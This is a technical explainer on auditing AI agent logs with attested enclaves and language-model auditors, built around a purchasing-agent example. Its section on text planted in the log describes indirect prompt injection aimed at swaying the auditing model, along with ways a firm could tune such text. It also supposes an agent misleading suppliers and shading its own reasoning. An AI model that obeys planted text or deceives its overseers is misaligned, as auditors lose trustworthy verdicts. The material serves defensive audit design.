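*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) puts an open language model in an enclave and has it carry out a plan that both parties have negotiated and signed. The plan lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted outputs. Each step is either Python code, which the parties sign word for word, or a prompt for a named model. The parties can appeal against mistakes.

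The design's main application is close to a log audit. An AI company wants to monitor customers' conversations for misuse, and a customer wants to limit what the company can look for. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. The company encrypts each conversation with this key and stores only the ciphertext. To run a check, the company sends the enclave the signed plan, the encrypted logs and its query. The enclave rejects any query outside the plan. If the plan allows the query, the enclave decrypts the logs and releases only the agreed output. A short conventional program can limit that output to a single bit, so even a misbehaving model could reveal at most one bit per run through the output.

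The encryption protects past conversations from the company only if the company follows the rules, because it handles each conversation before encrypting it and nothing in the enclave can prove that it did not keep a readable copy. *Auditor-in-a-Box* distinguishes a positive commitment, which shows that the agreed check ran, from a negative commitment, which shows that nothing else is being done. The enclave provides only the positive commitment, so for the negative one the proposal relies on auditors who regularly visit the company and inspect its systems.

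The chip seals the private key to one exact program, so only that program on that chip can recover it. A firm that has to keep logs for years would therefore need a secure way to move the key to another chip or a new version of the program. Without one, the stored logs would become unreadable if the chip failed or the developers fixed a bug in the program.

The prototype runs in a real confidential virtual machine from the provider Tinfoil. In its example, a user uploads some of her chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work. The enclave classifies the conversations and releases totals only for groups of at least three. The prototype shows how the steps fit together, but it doesn't show that they are secure. Anyone can sign in to the demo as either party and see both sides' data, a restart may erase the data, and no hostile party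 has tried to break the system.

### How close anyone has come to agent logs

The table compares the tests, and adds a Google system that is already in routine use.

| System | Data in the test | Host | What leaves the enclave | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Public model and benchmarks | Amazon | One score per benchmark | Real |
| PySyft pilot of 2026 (OpenMined) | Proprietary model, unreleased prompts | Google | Evaluation results | Real, with GPUs |
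| Agentic Witnessing (Rowstron) | 21 code repositories | The researcher's PC | One of four answers per question | Emulated |
| *Auditor-in-a-Box* | Chat messages | Tinfoil | Totals by category | Real |
| Google's usage analytics | Records of AI use from phones | Google | Totals with random noise | Real |

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case of an outside auditor querying a company's agent logs through an enclave. Google's system comes closest among those in production. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A phone encrypts a record of how someone used an AI feature and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service in an enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in enclaves. A language model can then summarise each record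 separately, and another program totals the results and adds random noise to hide any individual's contribution.

Google uses the system in the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the model classifies conversations, for example by topic or by whether the user is frustrated. This shows that enclaves can analyse sensitive records of AI use in a working product. But Google is analysing its own service, and its users, unlike the firm in the purchasing audit, have little reason to falsify the totals. Noise that hardly affects a total across thousands of phones could also make a count of 3 useless.

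A log audit could still use the separate key service. In *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a bug fix could make old records unreadable. The key service can avoid this because its policies can authorise several versions of a program.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that runs agents in a confidential virtual machine and records their actions there. The log covers the tasks agents receive, their calls to tools and to other agents, and the decisions of the program that enforces their permissions. Users receive the relevant part of the log with each result and can check that a genuine Omega system wrote it. They read the entries themselves, whereas an auditor of the purchasing log would receive only a number.

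### From the query to the signed answer

An auditor could combine the parts of these systems into a design for the purchasing audit, though nobody has published a test of the combination. A cloud provider would host an SEV-SNP enclave. The counting program would be conventional code, because the log stores amounts and approvals in fixed fields. The log, dates and intermediate figures in this example are invented.

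The firm commits to its log before it knows the query. Every night from July 1 to September 30, it hashes the day's records together with the previous night's hash, signs the result, and sends it to the auditor. The September 30 hash is the log commitment for the whole quarter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses signed hashes similarly. The verifier first receives only the hashes, and can later demand that the other party enter some of the underlying data into a secure environment, which produces an answer in an agreed format.

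On October 5, the firm gives the auditor the log's field names and a few hundred made-up records. The auditor uses them to write the counting program. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes this method for AI systems. The program counts a successful call to the payment tool as a payment. For each payment above $10,000, it looks for an earlier approval with the same payment number from an account on a list of human staff. The firm reviews the source code, and both parties sign a plan that fixes the code, the time range and the output, which is a single whole number. Each party then compiles the code and computes the measurement it expects.

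On October 12, the cloud provider launches the enclave, which generates a key pair. The auditor and the firm each send a nonce and receive a signed report containing the public key. Both check the measurement and the firmware version. The firm then encrypts the log so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it. The auditor sends the log commitment.

The enclave decrypts the log, repeats the nightly hashing, and compares the result with the commitment. Like Rowstron's agent, it stops if they differ. If the records came from several systems in different formats, it would then convert them to a single format. Bicakci performs a similar conversion for grant applications outside the enclave, and records a hash of the document before and after. This works for an agency converting someone else's application, but a firm converting its own log could drop records during the conversion. When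 the conversion runs inside the enclave, the measurement also covers the conversion code.

The program finds 2,140 payment calls above $10,000. Of these, 61 failed, which leaves 2,079 payments. It finds a matching human approval for 2,076 of them and none for the other 3. A filter checks that the output is a whole number between 0 and 1,000,000. None of the intermediate figures leave the enclave.

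The enclave puts the answer 3 into the seven-field certificate, and the chip signs the report. Both parties receive the certificate without a countersignature, because the firm has already signed the plan and the log commitment and should not be able to veto an answer it dislikes. The auditor accepts the 3 only after checking the signature and every field.

The enclave also produces a private record, an idea taken from Agentic Witnessing. It lists the three payment numbers, encrypted so that only the firm can read them, and both parties keep a copy. The firm can then use the numbers to investigate the payments. If a manager approved one by phone, the firm may choose to show the auditor that record and explain. Finally, the enclave shuts down, which erases the decrypted log and the private key from its memory.

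## Agreeing on the query and keeping it secret

In the design for the purchasing audit, the firm reads the auditor's source code before uploading the log. Otherwise, a dishonest auditor could submit a program that supposedly counts payments but returns 14, the percentage discount one supplier gives the firm.

The auditor may have an equally good reason to hide the code. A firm that learns the query early enough can prepare for it, for example by filling in missing approvals. Knowing the questions can distort a test even when nobody intends to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training of about half of 31 language models. Staff who know what an auditor counts may likewise tidy that part of the records first.

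Researchers have proposed four ways to resolve the conflict. The parties can sign a plan that both can read, the firm can commit to its log before it sees the query, the enclave can run a hidden query in a sandbox, or a second enclave can inspect the hidden query and certify what it does.

### A plan that both sides can read

The parties to an *Auditor-in-a-Box* plan negotiate it like a contract: one drafts it, the other edits it, and both sign. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the same kind of protocol, in which both parties must sign again to change the agreed scope. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a regulator checking whether a business stores customers' data insecurely. The regulator and the business agree on a language model, a prompt,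 and YES or NO as the only possible answers.

A plan that the firm can read protects the firm but reveals the auditor's question. The parties could reveal less by signing a template with one value left blank. The purchasing plan might say that the program counts payments above *X* without a human approval, where *X* is any multiple of $1,000 up to $100,000. The auditor would choose $10,000 and encrypt that value so that only the enclave could read it. The firm would know that the audit concerned approvals, but not which payments it covered. The firm could still find *X* by hashing the query with each of the 100 possible amounts and comparing the results with the query hash in the certificate, unless the hashed data included a secret random number.

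Someone also has to read the code, and *Double Blind Evals* identifies code review and legal agreements, rather than computing power, as the main bottleneck. Approval also doesn't limit what the code can do once it runs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenMined's PySyft. Versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and they ran approved code inside the server's own process without proper isolation. If a reviewer missed one malicious line, an attacker could have taken control of the whole server. The Gemini pilot used version 0.10, which is outside the affected range.

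### Committing to the log before the query arrives

If the auditor mainly worries that the firm will alter the log, the query needs to stay secret only until the log can no longer change. The purchasing audit already works this way. The firm sees the query in October, after it has sent its last nightly hash, and by then it can no longer add an approval to a July record unnoticed.

Agentic Witnessing follows the same order, and in Rowstron's protocol the questions go straight to the agent in the enclave. But the firm sees each request the agent makes for the firm's files. After the audit, the firm can also decrypt a transcript that includes all the questions, so their secrecy ends then at the latest.

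That is enough for one audit but not for a series. By the next quarter, the firm knows that the auditor counts unapproved payments above $10,000, and its agent can avoid being counted by paying a $15,000 invoice in two parts. The firm may have guessed the query anyway if $10,000 is the limit in its purchasing policy.

An auditor can add some unpredictability by choosing records at random. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier can demand a random subset of the evidence. Random sampling works well for common faults but often misses rare ones. A random 1% of the payments would miss all three unapproved ones about 97% of the time, so the purchasing audit has to cover the whole log.

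Committing first doesn't protect the firm from a malicious query, so the firm will still want to read the code before the run. A firm that expects an answer of 3 could then back out on a pretext. The parties can limit this by settling the acceptable grounds for refusal before the firm commits, and by agreeing that any other refusal counts as a failed audit.

### A sandbox for a query the firm cannot read

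An auditor who wants to reuse a question has to keep it hidden from the firm permanently, so the enclave has to treat the query as hostile. Ordinary enclave software might not do this. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) points out that Confidential Containers, a system for running packaged software in enclaves, assumes that the code inside will not leak the data.

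*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) puts a sandbox inside an SEV-SNP enclave. The parties first agree on a manifest that lists each program, the data it may read, the outputs it may write, and who receives them. The enclave signs the manifest with a key covered by its attestation and rejects any later change. When the auditor's program arrives, the enclave quarantines it and checks which system functions it requests. It would discard, for example, a counting program that requested network access. An accepted program runs in WebAssembly, a format first designed for running code safely in web browsers.

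The sandbox slows queries by an acceptable amount. In a test on a database of five million rows, it made full scans about 1.5 times slower and individual lookups about twice as slow, while AMD's memory protection added roughly 3% overhead. A count over 1,000,000 records would take little extra time.

Its weakness, which Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge, is that it controls access but not the flow of information. The program that returns a supplier's discount would pass, because it reads the log and writes one whole number, as the manifest allows. It could also send a signal by varying how long it runs. They suggest that the data's owner could supply an output filter, but a simple filter can check only that 14 is a permitted number, not why the program chose it. The firm would have to rely on the answer being too small to carry much information.

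*Double Blind Evals* proposes hiding only part of the code. Each side shows the other its program with the secret passages blacked out, and the enclave guarantees that those passages call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The Gemini pilot did not fully achieve this because Google's model depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. The parties therefore could not inspect or allow-list all the code. The evaluators at AVERI knew this and went ahead, but a firm facing a hostile auditor might not accept the same risk.

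### A certificate for the hidden query

A firm might accept a query it cannot read if something it trusts has checked it. In property-based attestation, the evidence shows that a program has a certain property, such as never using the network, rather than which program it is. *Attestable Audit*, Takuma Imamura's paper for a workshop that opened in October 2026, traces the idea to work from 2004. That work pointed out that a program's hash identifies the program but does not reveal what it does.

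Hiding the source also means the firm can no longer compile the code and compute the expected measurement. According to *Kettle* (2026), an attested build provides hardware-signed evidence that a known build environment received certain source code and produced a certain program. The firm can check this evidence instead of repeating the build, but it has to trust more hardware.

Imamura combines the two. The paper's example is a software developer with secret code, but in the purchasing audit the auditor would take the developer's place and the firm would be the party to convince:

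1. The auditor sends the query's source code to a build enclave, which compiles it and signs a build certificate.
2. The auditor sends the same source to a checking enclave, which runs agreed analysis tools on it and signs an audit certificate.
3. The firm verifies both certificates. The software in these two enclaves is public, so the firm can work out their measurements for itself.
4. The firm asks the counting enclave for an attestation report before it uploads the log.

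The certificates cover these values:

build certificate: source hash, build-settings hash, measurement of the compiled program

audit certificate: source hash, build-settings hash, tool settings, verdict (plus a hash of any private material, such as a proof, that the tools used)

If both have the same source and build-settings hashes, and the measurement matches the counting enclave's, then the program about to read the log was built from the source code that received the verdict. The firm never sees that source code.

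How much assurance this gives depends on the tools. A proof checker could establish that the program reads only the fields for amount, status and approval, which would rule out the discount trick if the discount is stored elsewhere. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and can show only that no failure appeared in those runs. A language model could read the source and look for leaks, but Shumailov and colleagues call that a "soft guarantee".

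The auditor can also run many checks and present only the favourable verdicts, so Imamura advises the relying party, here the firm, to prescribe the checks it requires. A short query is vulnerable to the same guessing attack on its hash as the threshold in the template. The prototype falls far short of the full design, producing only the audit certificate for a Python script in an SGX enclave, after a syntax check and a scan with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. Bandit was not built to check whether a script described as a count actually computes one.

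In *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues took a simpler route with SGX, placing a public verifier in the same enclave as the data. A special compiler inserts safety checks into the hidden program, for example before it writes to memory, and the verifier confirms that all the checks are present before the program runs. The part inside the enclave has only about 2,000 lines of code, few enough for a firm to review, and enforcing every rule slowed programs by 20% on average. The rules are general, such as a ban on writing outside the enclave's memory, so a program that follows them can still return the wrong number.

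### Whether the query asks the right thing

A query that both sides have read can still measure the wrong thing. The counting program may find no matching approval for a payment because nobody asked a manager, because the approval system failed to log a manager's approval, or because the approval reached the log a minute late. The program returns 3 in every case. That is an exact count of payments without a matching approval in the log, but all three payments could have complied with policy.

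*Auditor-in-a-Box* distinguishes questions that need a more capable model from questions that need more access. A lost approval needs more access, since no program can recover it from a log that never recorded it. But the query could narrow down the explanations by also reporting how many of the three payments fell in hours when the approval system recorded nothing. If the answer is 3, a logging fault is likely. If it is 0, the system was recording other approvals in those hours, and the missing ones look more suspicious. The firm would have to agree to disclose this second number.

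Dummy records help only if they include incomplete or irregular records. If every made-up purchasing record has a complete approval field, the auditor may never think about missing approvals. It would be better to plant some faults, such as a late approval or a payment split in two, and see how the program classifies them.

Language models can take a badly worded question very literally. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code and asked whether the code would compile, the verdict included the point that Python is interpreted, not compiled. Rowstron concluded that audit questions need careful wording.

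### Appeals against a wrong answer

*Auditor-in-a-Box* expects mistakes and gives the audited party a fixed period to appeal. The reasoning is that if a flag is wrong, some fact must exist that would show it, and the flagged party has every reason to produce that fact. It can do so in two ways:

- It can submit a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that triggered the flag, and have the enclave repeat the check.
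- It can propose another question whose answer would explain the flag, for example whether an apparent reference to a public figure is really the internal name of a product.

The enclave evaluates either kind using prompts that both parties have signed. This should stop the audited party from smuggling data out and the other party from widening the scope.

Only the additional question suits the purchasing audit. The firm could ask whether the approval system was down when the three payments went out. Correcting the data would mean adding approvals to the log, which a dishonest firm would want to do, and the log would no longer match its commitment.

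*Auditor-in-a-Box* acknowledges that a dishonest party could also use appeals to probe the check, resubmitting slightly different versions until one gets through. It proposes a public ledger that the enclave can add to but nobody can delete from. The enclave records every appeal, accepted or rejected, and a language model adds a summary of a few words for each accepted one. A dishonest firm would leave a long trail of rejections on the ledger, rather than the occasional correction expected from an honest one.

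The ledger exposes probing but does not prevent it, and a few appeals may be enough to reveal a hidden threshold. Suppose the rules let the firm ask whether a flag would disappear if the payment had been smaller. With 100 possible thresholds, the firm could find the right one in seven such appeals. A plan with a hidden threshold should cap the number of appeals or exclude questions of this kind. A firm that can read the query does not need to appeal. It can run the program on its own copy of the log, or test an open language model on its own computers as often as it likes, and nothing will appear on the ledger.

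The claim in *Auditor-in-a-Box* that this procedure can resolve "basically any dispute" is too strong. The fault that lost the three approvals may also have left no record of itself, so an innocent firm would have nothing to submit. Appeals also correct only counts that are too high, because a firm has no reason to contest a 3 that should be 5.

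## Language models as auditors, and GPU enclaves

A conventional program can count unapproved payments, but an auditor may also want to know whether the agent misled any supplier, which no field in the log records. In one conversation, the agent writes that a competitor has offered $14.20 a unit. Whether this is a lie depends on the quotes elsewhere in the log, and perhaps on whether the competitor's price included delivery. A search for "competitor" would find this message along with thousands of honest ones, and would miss a message like "you're not the cheapest this time".

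A language model can read the conversation, find the quotes and compare them. But the auditor then has to trust the model's judgement as well as the enclave. The model also needs far more computing power than a count does, so the enclave usually has to include GPUs.

### Trusted capable model environments

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues set out what it would take for a language model to stand in for a trusted third party. They call the arrangement a trusted capable model environment. Each party *i* holds a private input *xᵢ*, and together the parties want to know

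y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

for an agreed function *F*. The result should be correct, and no party should learn anything else about another's input. In the supplier audit, the firm's input would be the log, and the auditor's might be a confidential complaint from a supplier.

Cryptographers have protocols with the same goals, known as secure multi-party computation. These need *F* as a circuit of simple logical steps, and the work grows with the size of the circuit. Nobody has a practical circuit for "did the agent mislead this supplier?", but a prompt can state the question in a sentence. The parties agree on the prompt, the model, and limits on the inputs and outputs. The environment then needs three properties:

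- Statelessness: the model keeps nothing from the data it processes.
- Explicit information flow control: fixed rules determine what enters and leaves, and the parties can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- A trustworthy and capable model: it can do the task to a standard that all parties accept.

An enclave can provide much of the statelessness and flow control. It starts afresh for each audit, its measurement can cover the model and the prompt, and a filter can restrict the output to YES or NO. However, an enclave can't make the model itself reliable. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for backdoors and tested it on the task, and that monitoring tools can stop it if it is compromised.

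They acknowledge that these guarantees are heuristic and therefore weaker than a cryptographic proof. Part of the weakness is that some audit questions have no exact *F* to compute. For example, if the agent wrote "we have other offers" when the only other offer had expired the day before, two careful people could disagree about whether it misled the supplier.

### How a GPU enclave works

A CPU enclave does not protect data that it sends to an ordinary GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes two remedies: building the protection into the GPU or other AI chip, or connecting a CPU enclave to a chip that lacks it. NVIDIA builds it in. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how its GPUs work with Intel's TDX:

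1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and boots the GPU in confidential mode. The GPU's memory is now closed to the host.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU open an encrypted session. The GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.
3. The virtual machine encrypts the model and the log records and puts the ciphertext in a shared buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches it and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU also travel in encrypted form.
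4. If the model needs several GPUs, they encrypt the traffic between them.

Sources differ on how well the GPU protects data in its own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the data stays encrypted there too, but they measured speed and assumed the security held. Shumailov and colleagues say that two older NVIDIA chips, the H100 and H200, have no equivalent of the CPU's memory protection and no built-in way to guarantee statelessness. Operators therefore have to isolate these chips physically and switch them off and on again between uses. They could do this for a log audit that runs once a quarter.

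NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three GPU generations that support confidential computing: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Rubin. The Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected domain. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to extend this protection across a whole rack, which matters for models too large for a single server.

### Joining the two attestations

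The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine but not the GPU attached to it. The GPU produces a separate report, which the auditor can trace to NVIDIA, but that report does not identify the program using the GPU. An auditor who received the two reports separately could find both valid and still be deceived, because the host might have connected the virtual machine to an unprotected GPU and sent the auditor a report from a different GPU.

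To rule this out, the software in the virtual machine can check the GPU's report itself, over the encrypted session and with a fresh nonce, before it loads the log. It then includes a hash of that report in its own report data. For the supplier audit, the report data would cover the six values in the purchasing certificate, plus a model hash and the hash of the GPU's report. The query hash would cover the prompt and the output rule, and the model hash would cover the weights and the settings. The auditor would have to check the firmware versions and revocation lists of two vendors instead of one. The auditor would also rely on the CPU enclave to check the GPU, so anyone with a stolen CPU signing key could vouch for an unprotected GPU.

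### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to have a total overhead of about five times, but recent measurements are much lower. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented machine on Google's cloud, and Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight of the newer B200 GPUs.

| Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
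|---|---|
| One H100, 7-billion-parameter model (Wang and colleagues) | 15% |
| One H100, 30-billion-parameter model (Wang and colleagues) | 17% |
| One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 34–39% |
| One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Eight B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens (Asad and Grunseid) | About 3% |
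| The same eight B200s and model, answers of 256 tokens (Asad and Grunseid) | 14% |

Wang and colleagues report the losses they measured as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the lower speed, whereas the percentages in the table are relative to the speed without protection. They also found that the first token of each answer took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, since the GPU's calculations take only slightly longer. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In one test, producing each new token for a batch of requests took about 185 such pieces, which added 2.28 milliseconds. Bundling the pieces removes most of this delay, and in a synthetic test it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The large slowdowns with standard software occurred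 because the GPU sat idle while each new token travelled back to the CPU. A patch fixed this, but no patch removes the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs.

Audits typically have long inputs and short outputs, a pattern that an enclave can slow considerably when the model is spread over several GPUs, depending on how the operator divides it. With inputs of 32,000 tokens and short answers, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.5% performance loss when GPUs shared each attention layer and constantly exchanged results. The loss was 1.9% with a different model, where each GPU handled attention by itself. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty on the H200 shrinks as inputs and batches grow, which also suits audits.

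Suppose the log in the supplier audit contains 10,000 conversations of about 4,000 tokens each, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each one. At the rates Asad and Grunseid measured for the 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, the job would take 74 minutes with protection and 71 without, which is too small a difference to affect the choice between them.

These results warrant some caution. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, though their best results agree with NVIDIA's own claim of up to 98% of normal performance. They did not measure how long start-up and attestation take. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot disabled, so their machine was not fully secured.

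### Which model reads the log, and who else does

Rowstron writes that the auditing agent can either run a small open model, such as one with 8 billion parameters, inside the enclave, or send what it reads to a frontier model over the network. He tested only the second option. It has since become possible for the frontier model's provider to run that model in an enclave too.

| Arrangement | Who can read the parts of the log that the model processes | What the certificate can establish about the model |
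|---|---|---|
| Open model inside the audit enclave | Nobody outside the enclave | Exactly which weights and settings ran |
| Frontier model over the network | The model's provider | Which service the enclave contacted |
| Frontier model in the provider's enclave | Nobody outside the two enclaves | Which build ran, though outsiders may be unable to inspect it |

If the audit uses a frontier model over the network, the provider could replace the model between two audits without changing the enclave's measurement. Rowstron suggests that the firm supply the access key for the service, so that the firm's existing confidentiality agreement applies. But an account holder can sometimes see its own usage records, which might reveal the auditor's questions to the firm.

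Some firms already worry about what model providers see. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Anthropic has since announced a service that keeps customers' Claude logs in the customers' own cloud, under their own keys, while Anthropic runs the detection on them. *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Wells Fargo's security chief, who says the bank asked for this arrangement. An attested enclave could also prove to an outsider which check ran, which holding the logs and keys does not do by itself.

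The open model no longer has to be small. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights and also tested one with 397 billion parameters. Frontier models are starting to appear in enclaves as well. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini models were in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can place close to their own data, and could run there under confidential computing. Dell and SpaceXAI use the same technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect SpaceXAI's models on customers' premises. OpenAI was reportedly testing confidential inference in November. Anthropic has published a design with Pattern Labs but doesn't appear to have launched a service. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives a chance of about 70% that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch one by mid-2027.

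Ordinary customers can already buy confidential inference. In September 2026, Cohere added it at no extra charge to Model Vault, its service for running Cohere models on dedicated machines. The service combines TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere says every request returns an attestation report, though Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. One Google Cloud customer says it chose Google's confidential machines because they provide signed attestation of both CPU and GPU.

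Products built to protect a model do not necessarily protect a log. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal lets an AI company run its models on someone else's servers while keeping the servers' owner out. The AI company operates the machine, so in a log audit the firm would need a further guarantee against the AI company. Secret weights are another difficulty. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a full attestation practically requires open models and open-source software, because the parties cannot otherwise examine what the measurement represents. Cohere plans to publish its serving software, which would let outsiders check that the software doesn't keep or export prompts, but they would still have to judge the model by testing it.

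### Errors and repeatability

The certificate shows which model processed which text with which prompt, but the model's verdict may still be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on a problem with a definite answer. They gave it a thousand random graphs, with each node in one of three colours, and asked whether any two connected nodes shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings.

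These figures are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. But the researchers also noticed that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it performed the check correctly, which suggests splitting the work between the model and conventional code. In the supplier audit, the model could extract each claim about a competitor's price as a number and a date, and conventional code could then compare these with the quotes in the log.

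Rowstron's results were mixed. An early draft of his paper described limits on the number of questions, which he had not yet programmed, and the system correctly reported that they were missing from the code. However, 18 of 63 answers changed in a rerun that should not have affected them. For one repository, the system also reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the comparison tool found none. In an audit, this kind of mistake would lead to a false accusation against the firm.

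Even a low error rate can spoil a count of rare events. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 supplier conversations are misleading, and that the model detects 90% of misleading conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 18 misleading conversations and about 100 honest ones, for a total of 118. The auditor can correct for this if both rates are known:

estimated number = (flags − N × f) / (s − f)

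Here *N* is the number of conversations, *s* is the share of misleading ones that the model detects, and *f* is the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags. With the figures above, the estimate is 20. But if *f* could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the estimate ranges from 31 down to 9. Measuring *f* that precisely would take about 10,000 honest conversations that people had already checked, as many as the audit covers. It would be more useful to treat the 118 flags as a shortlist for a reviewer whom both parties accept to read.

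Repeatability is a separate problem from accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time or the right answer only some of the time. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Operators can switch this off, but changing the hardware or the batch size can still cause small rounding differences that alter a borderline answer. Running the check five times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation, but it won't correct an error repeated in every run.

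A dishonest firm could also exploit uncontrolled repetition. If a borderline log passes in 30% of runs, a firm that runs the audit four times and keeps the best result has a 76% chance of passing. The plan should therefore fix the number of runs. The enclave could also derive the model's random choices from the auditor's nonce, so rerunning the audit with the same nonce gives the same answer, as far as the hardware allows.

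### Text planted in the log

A language model may treat part of a logged message as an instruction, whereas the counting program treats the text only as data. Anyone who writes to the log can therefore try to sway the model's verdict, for example by telling it how to rule or by describing the agent's conduct misleadingly. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An output filter doesn't stop it, because the wrong verdict is still an answer the filter permits.

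Rowstron accepts that an auditing model cannot avoid reading such text and relies on the signed hash chain to preserve evidence of it. The firm hashes its files before the audit begins, so any planted text must already be in them. In the purchasing audit, the nightly hashes would make planting even harder, because text in a July record would have to influence the answer to a question that the firm first saw in October.

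A general plea for leniency might sway the answers to many questions, though. If the audit uses an open model, the firm can also test different wordings on its own copy until one works. Shumailov and colleagues mention this as a reason to avoid open models, even though such models are better suited to attestation. A closed model makes this testing harder, but the firm can still experiment through the provider's ordinary paid service.

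The auditor needs the firm's help to read the signed record. An auditor has little reason to ask for that help after a favourable verdict, and a guilty firm would want to refuse it. The contract would therefore have to let the auditor, or a neutral expert, open a random selection of transcripts whatever the verdict.

Detection is the other safeguard. Rowstron suggests that the auditor ask the agent whether the files contain signs of an injection attempt. The agent's check for files missing from search results could also expose a planted file that the firm tried to hide. He thinks a cheating firm would probably be caught, but his experiments did not include one. A model that looks for planted text has to read it, and may be influenced by it too. A conventional filter for suspicious phrases avoids this problem, but it can be evaded by rewording and will flag harmless messages such as "please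 ignore my previous invoice".

Rowstron leaves the remaining cases to legal or contractual sanctions. These work best when the text clearly came from the firm, which will often be hard to establish in an agent log. Suppliers write part of the log, and one with a grievance could plant text to make the firm look guilty. The agent writes another part, and its reasoning may describe its own conduct favourably even if nobody meant to deceive an auditor. Withholding that reasoning from the auditing model would remove this influence, but it might also remove the best evidence that the agent knew a quote was false. A contract could avoid questions of intent by treating any planted text as a failed audit, but then a hostile supplier could make the firm fail with a single email.

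## Whether the enclave saw the whole, current log

A firm can get a better answer by leaving records out of its log, without planting anything in it. Suppose the purchasing agent's log has 1,000,000 records, and two of the three unapproved payments are in the last 20,000, which cover about two days of work. If the firm uploads only the first 980,000 records, a genuine enclave running the correct program will count one unapproved payment and sign the answer 1. Every check of the hardware and the code will succeed, because the enclave receives only what the host gives it.

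### Five ways to supply the wrong log

Records can be missing or outdated for different reasons, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

- Omission: the agent makes a payment, and nothing records it.
- Alteration: someone changes, deletes or reorders records inside the log, for example to add an approval to a July payment.
- Truncation: someone cuts off the end of the log, as in the example above.
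- Rollback, or replay: the firm supplies an older version of the log that was genuine at the time, together with the signature it had then.
- Forking: the firm maintains two versions and shows one to its regulator and the other to its insurer.

Truncation and rollback can leave the enclave with the same 980,000 records. In truncation, the firm cuts off the end of the log but presents the latest signature, so the two don't match. In rollback, it presents the log of September 28 with that day's signature. These match, and the auditor can detect the deception only by knowing that a later signature exists. Rollback also works on other data. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) gives the example of cloud operators who look at sensitive data and then roll back the audit system to hide that they did.

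### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain, like the one that records an Agentic Witnessing session, can cover an agent log. If someone changes record 500,000, none of the later hashes will match. However, the firm controls the log and can recompute those hashes in seconds. If it deletes everything after record 980,000, it doesn't need to recompute any hashes, because the remaining links are still valid.

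According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), Schneier and Kelsey originally used hash-chained logs to protect the entries a computer had written before an intruder took control of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a log for AI agents, similarly assumes that the attacker arrives at some moment and that everything written earlier should be protected. But a dishonest firm controls its log from the first record, so there are no earlier entries to protect.

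A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. A tree for 1,000,000 records has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The root binds the firm to every record, as the last hash of a chain does, but the tree also allows two kinds of short proof.

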